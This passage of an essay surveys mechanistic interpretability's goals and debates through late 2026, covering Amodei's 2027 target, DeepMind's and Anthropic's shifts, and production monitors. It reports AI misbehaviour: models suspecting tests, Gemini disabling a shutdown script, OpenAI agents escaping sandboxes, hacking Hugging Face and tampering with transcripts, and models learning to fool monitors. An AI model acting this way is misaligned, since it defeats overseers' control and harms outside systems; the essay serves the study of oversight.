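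The measure failed on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the only evaluation where the model often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. There, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read what the model wrote. The fifty tokens sampled at random from a response of several thousand usually missed the relevant passage, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

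## What have researchers promised, and what do they expect now?

Mechanistic interpretability began with the hope of explaining whole networks. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described Anthropic's research as laying a foundation, and he treated superposition as the first obstacle to overcome and scaling as a longer-term problem. By December 2026, the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both prioritized nearer-term uses over a complete explanation, though some researchers still defend the original goal.

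### Anthropic's goal for 2027

The best-known deadline comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that the company wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or three to eight years after the company's target.

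Amodei saw interpretability as urgent because he thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027, and he found it unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they worked. He argued that behaviour is poor evidence about a model that might be deceiving its testers. Developers also discover jailbreaks only by trying them, but looking inside the model might let them block jailbreaks systematically. Lenders cannot use an opaque model where the law requires them to explain a mortgage decision.

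He imagined the tool as something like a medical scan. Developers would scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power, treat what they found with further training, and scan again. He advised against training directly on the scan's results, because the scan would then stop being an independent check. He acknowledged that Anthropic had found only about 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, perhaps 3% of the total, since he believed that even a small model might have a billion or more. To allow more time for this work, he wanted governments to restrict chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years.

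### Google DeepMind drops the full account

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied the next month in a personal capacity. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he agreed that a clever model could fake its outputs but argued that interpretability has equally serious flaws. He doubted that studying either a model's outputs or its internals would give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. One difficulty is that researchers can't show a model contains no deception unless they are sure they haven't missed any, and nobody knows whether that takes understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%.

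One commenter proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood. Another replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts it covered. Nanda added that a reconstruction can carry hidden information in the exact values of its latents, and that many parts that make sense individually may combine in unexpected ways.

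He still wanted interpretability as one layer of defence among several, which is valuable if it makes different mistakes from the other layers. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 10% of dangerous cases, and another that reads its activations misses half. If they fail independently, 5% of dangerous cases escape both, but if the second misses every case the first misses, 10% still escape.

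Later in 2025, the podcast host Robert Wiblin summed up Nanda's view by calling the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". On 1 December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. They were disappointed with the progress made, including their own. Dictionary error showed "no signs of going away", and models increasingly worked through long conversations and tool calls. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. Models designed to be readable did not seem to be getting cheap enough for frontier use. The team did not rule out that complete reverse engineering would work with more time, and called it one bet among several.

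Under the new approach, researchers choose a long-term safety goal and then a "proxy task" that would measure progress towards it on today's models. They try the simplest methods first. Anyone following a hunch gets a fixed period, ideally two weeks, before having to show that it helps with such a task. The team adopted this rule because of its experience in 2024, when it spent much of the year on sparse autoencoders but learned little in the first half because nobody could say how useful a smaller but non-zero reconstruction error was.

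### What simple methods achieved

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's system card. In 100 scenarios designed to elicit misaligned behavior, the model never took the misaligned action, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that represented this suspicion. Some were as simple as the difference between its activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When the researchers steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. With some directions it also took the misaligned action in up to 8% or 9% of cases, though the rate was between 0% and 5% in most settings. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

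Nanda and colleagues saw this as interpretability researchers repairing a broken evaluation. Anthropic was more cautious about the cause and thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases. In either case, directions from sparse autoencoders did not beat one taken from a single pair of prompts.

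In a second case, DeepMind researchers investigated a model's behaviour without needing access to its internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down partway through, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt said clearly that shutdown did, the model always complied.

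In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reached the same conclusion as Peng and colleagues, that dictionaries help with discovery but probes and steering do better on known concepts, as in the harmful-intent experiment. But the model's suspicion in the Sonnet case and its confusion in the Gemini case were already stated in its output. Neither example tests whether interpretability can find the problems Amodei's scan is meant for, which are those that nobody suspects and that a model's output doesn't mention.

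### The defence of the full programme

Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of the company's study of how dictionaries scale, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), within a week of DeepMind's announcement. He compared testing a model from outside to debugging a program with print statements, each of which gives a few bits of possibly misleading information. A real debugger, he argued, shows at once which assumptions were wrong. He added that future systems will differ from current ones, and that a fix nobody understands can fail without warning.

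Gao, speaking for himself and not OpenAI, thought progress had been faster than the pessimists allowed. The 2022 circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences had over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and left out the MLP blocks. OpenAI's weight-sparse models do tasks of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result in a day. He acknowledged that the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI trained those models to be readable. He also conceded that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far. He took this to mean that the field had a clear measure with plenty of room to improve, and he named an interpretable GPT-1 as a possible next step.

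The argument about unseen cases is stronger, and some arithmetic shows why. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3 / n

Running 100,000 tests without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3 in 100,000. A model that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail on 30,000 of them. This limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same in both, which the Sonnet result puts in doubt.

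The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, hopes to estimate such rates from the model's internal structure. Under the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), researchers would watch for structure as it forms during training and use what they find to improve a program that calculates the model's behaviour. Given a description of the likely inputs, the program would estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, even if no test had produced one. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. No step requires a person to read the explanation, which avoids one of the field's hardest problems. But the last step is the kind of training that Amodei warned against, and it is safe only if the model can't learn to fool the estimator. Winer presents all this as a hope, and researchers writing proofs about far smaller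 networks have already struggled to bound many small errors that follow no pattern.

A commenter who sided with Gao also worried about training against a signal. The commenter argued that a number of practical safety methods amount to finding a warning sign and optimising against it, and that using interpretability this way encourages models to hide the sign. Deep understanding might let developers correct the cause, and might be harder to fool. The pragmatists answer that a method must be shown to work on tasks, however elaborate it is. Nanda and colleagues said they would welcome a complex method that passed this test.

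Some critics of DeepMind's change thought that such tests would rule out the most important work. One pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and Nanda agreed that these could greatly reduce the risk.

### Can a large model have a short explanation?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025) that complex systems may be impossible to explain briefly enough for a person to follow. Hendrycks later called DeepMind's change of course "entirely foreseeable".

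Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year for 40 years gets through about 1.2 billion words, or 7 gigabytes of text. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so an explanation that one person could read in a working life would have to be nearly a hundred times smaller than the model. Such an explanation may still exist, because many of the parameters may be redundant, but the evidence from small models is discouraging. In the one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, covering 90% of the benefit took about 8 million connections, so the description was larger than the model.

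Defenders can reply that nobody has to understand the whole explanation at once, because a person could look up the relevant part for each question. A commenter on Gao's post answered that this helps less than it seems, because one must still show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. But the commenter wanted the work to continue, since its results seem more likely than those of the alternatives to carry over to very different systems.

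The neuron studies of late 2026 are the best new evidence for the defenders. If about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, the parts of a large model may be much easier to describe than researchers assumed in 2025. Henry quotes Goodfire's caveats that the percentages come from "preliminary audits" and that its graph for a trillion-parameter model covers "a hand-picked slice". The studies also do not reduce the number of connections.

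AI systems could do much of the describing. Labelling all 61 million poles in DeepSeek-V3's experts would cost about $300,000, at 5,000 tokens per label and a dollar per million tokens. Agents already write such labels. Agents that run experiments on each neuron would cost more, but still far less than human labour. Nanda named automated research as the main exception to his pessimism. He did not feel able to predict what "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center" might find, and he thought such a workforce was reasonably likely to exist before superintelligence. He would rather assign it first to overseeing other AI systems. Gao's supporter thought a research programme was promising if it could succeed with ten years of work and plenty of AI labour. That bar is much lower than DeepMind's, so part of the dispute is about how much time remains.

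### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic followed DeepMind in announcing a change of priorities. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was turning out to be tractable.

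Anthropic and DeepMind arrived at similar priorities for partly opposite reasons. DeepMind's researchers had been impressed by how much they could learn without looking inside a model. At Anthropic, Lindsey worries that this is becoming harder, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, like GPT-6 Astra, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. A commenter on Nanda's May 2025 post had expected this and warned against relying on written reasoning for the models that most need controlling. Lindsey also cites the demand for investigations after Claude models attacked real systems.

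### What the companies use interpretability for

Anthropic uses interpretability to investigate incidents, to audit models before release and, increasingly, to monitor them. It now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that turn activations into text, such as natural language autoencoders, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company is also improving the J-lens, which reads concepts from an activation. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate estimate to each and learns to discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they asked readers to treat the result like preliminary remarks at a lab meeting.

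In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described how it uses interpretability. It steers and probes models, investigates odd behaviour, and uses dictionaries for discovery. It also reads transcripts, and it found some awareness of being tested and signs of what it called frustration in those from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning. Its researchers once thought that methods using a model's internals were inherently more rigorous than those that don't. They now think that both kinds can mislead, and that confidence should come from combining several methods.

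OpenAI has been the most open about how far this research is from practical use. Its paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls mechanistic interpretability "less immediately useful" so far, though potentially more complete than other approaches, and describes the project as a very ambitious bet. OpenAI's response to an incident in July 2026 suggests that the tools contributed little at the time. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR and the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. Henry found that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

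The transcripts were imperfect evidence because the agents had researched how to alter them, and METR found small-scale tampering in about 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. That summer, as staff tried to explain the breaches, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

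### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

| Date | Goal or forecast | Can anyone test it? | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Amodei: reliable detection of most model problems by 2027 | Only after defining "reliable", "most" and "problem" | Behind |
| April 2025 | Amodei: reliable diagnosis of very advanced models in 5 to 10 years | Same difficulty | Not due until 2030 to 2035 |
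| May 2025 | Nanda: no highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence without a breakthrough | A success would refute it | Stands so far |
| December 2025 | Nanda and colleagues: near-complete reverse engineering is far out of reach | A success would refute it | Stands so far |
| December 2025 | Gao: an interpretable GPT-1 is possible | Yes, given an agreed test | Partial progress |
| December 2026 | Lindsey: research that helps safety within 6 to 18 months | Partly | On course |

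Amodei's goal for 2027 still has up to a year to run, depending on how one reads "by 2027". It is behind, since Anthropic's own team doesn't yet trust its tools as a main defence. In the company's 2026 cybersecurity incidents, investigators also found the problems by reading transcripts, and evidence from the model's internals came later and was weaker. Progress towards the goal is hard to measure in any case, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems from which to calculate the share detected. Hidden-goal audits come closest to providing one, because researchers know what they planted.

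GPT-1 had 12 layers and about 117 million parameters. The nearest result to Gao's goal is probably Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a four-layer model with a little over half as many parameters, but that decomposition is not yet robust. Lindsey's forecast covers June 2027 to June 2028 and looks on course because some monitors already run in production. Whether those monitors help will depend on how many problems they catch that a reader of the transcript would have missed.

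Prediction markets would be more informative if they covered such questions. The market attached to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* has a clear resolution rule but is about the post's popularity. It gave a 45% chance that the post would rank among LessWrong's top fifty of 2025.
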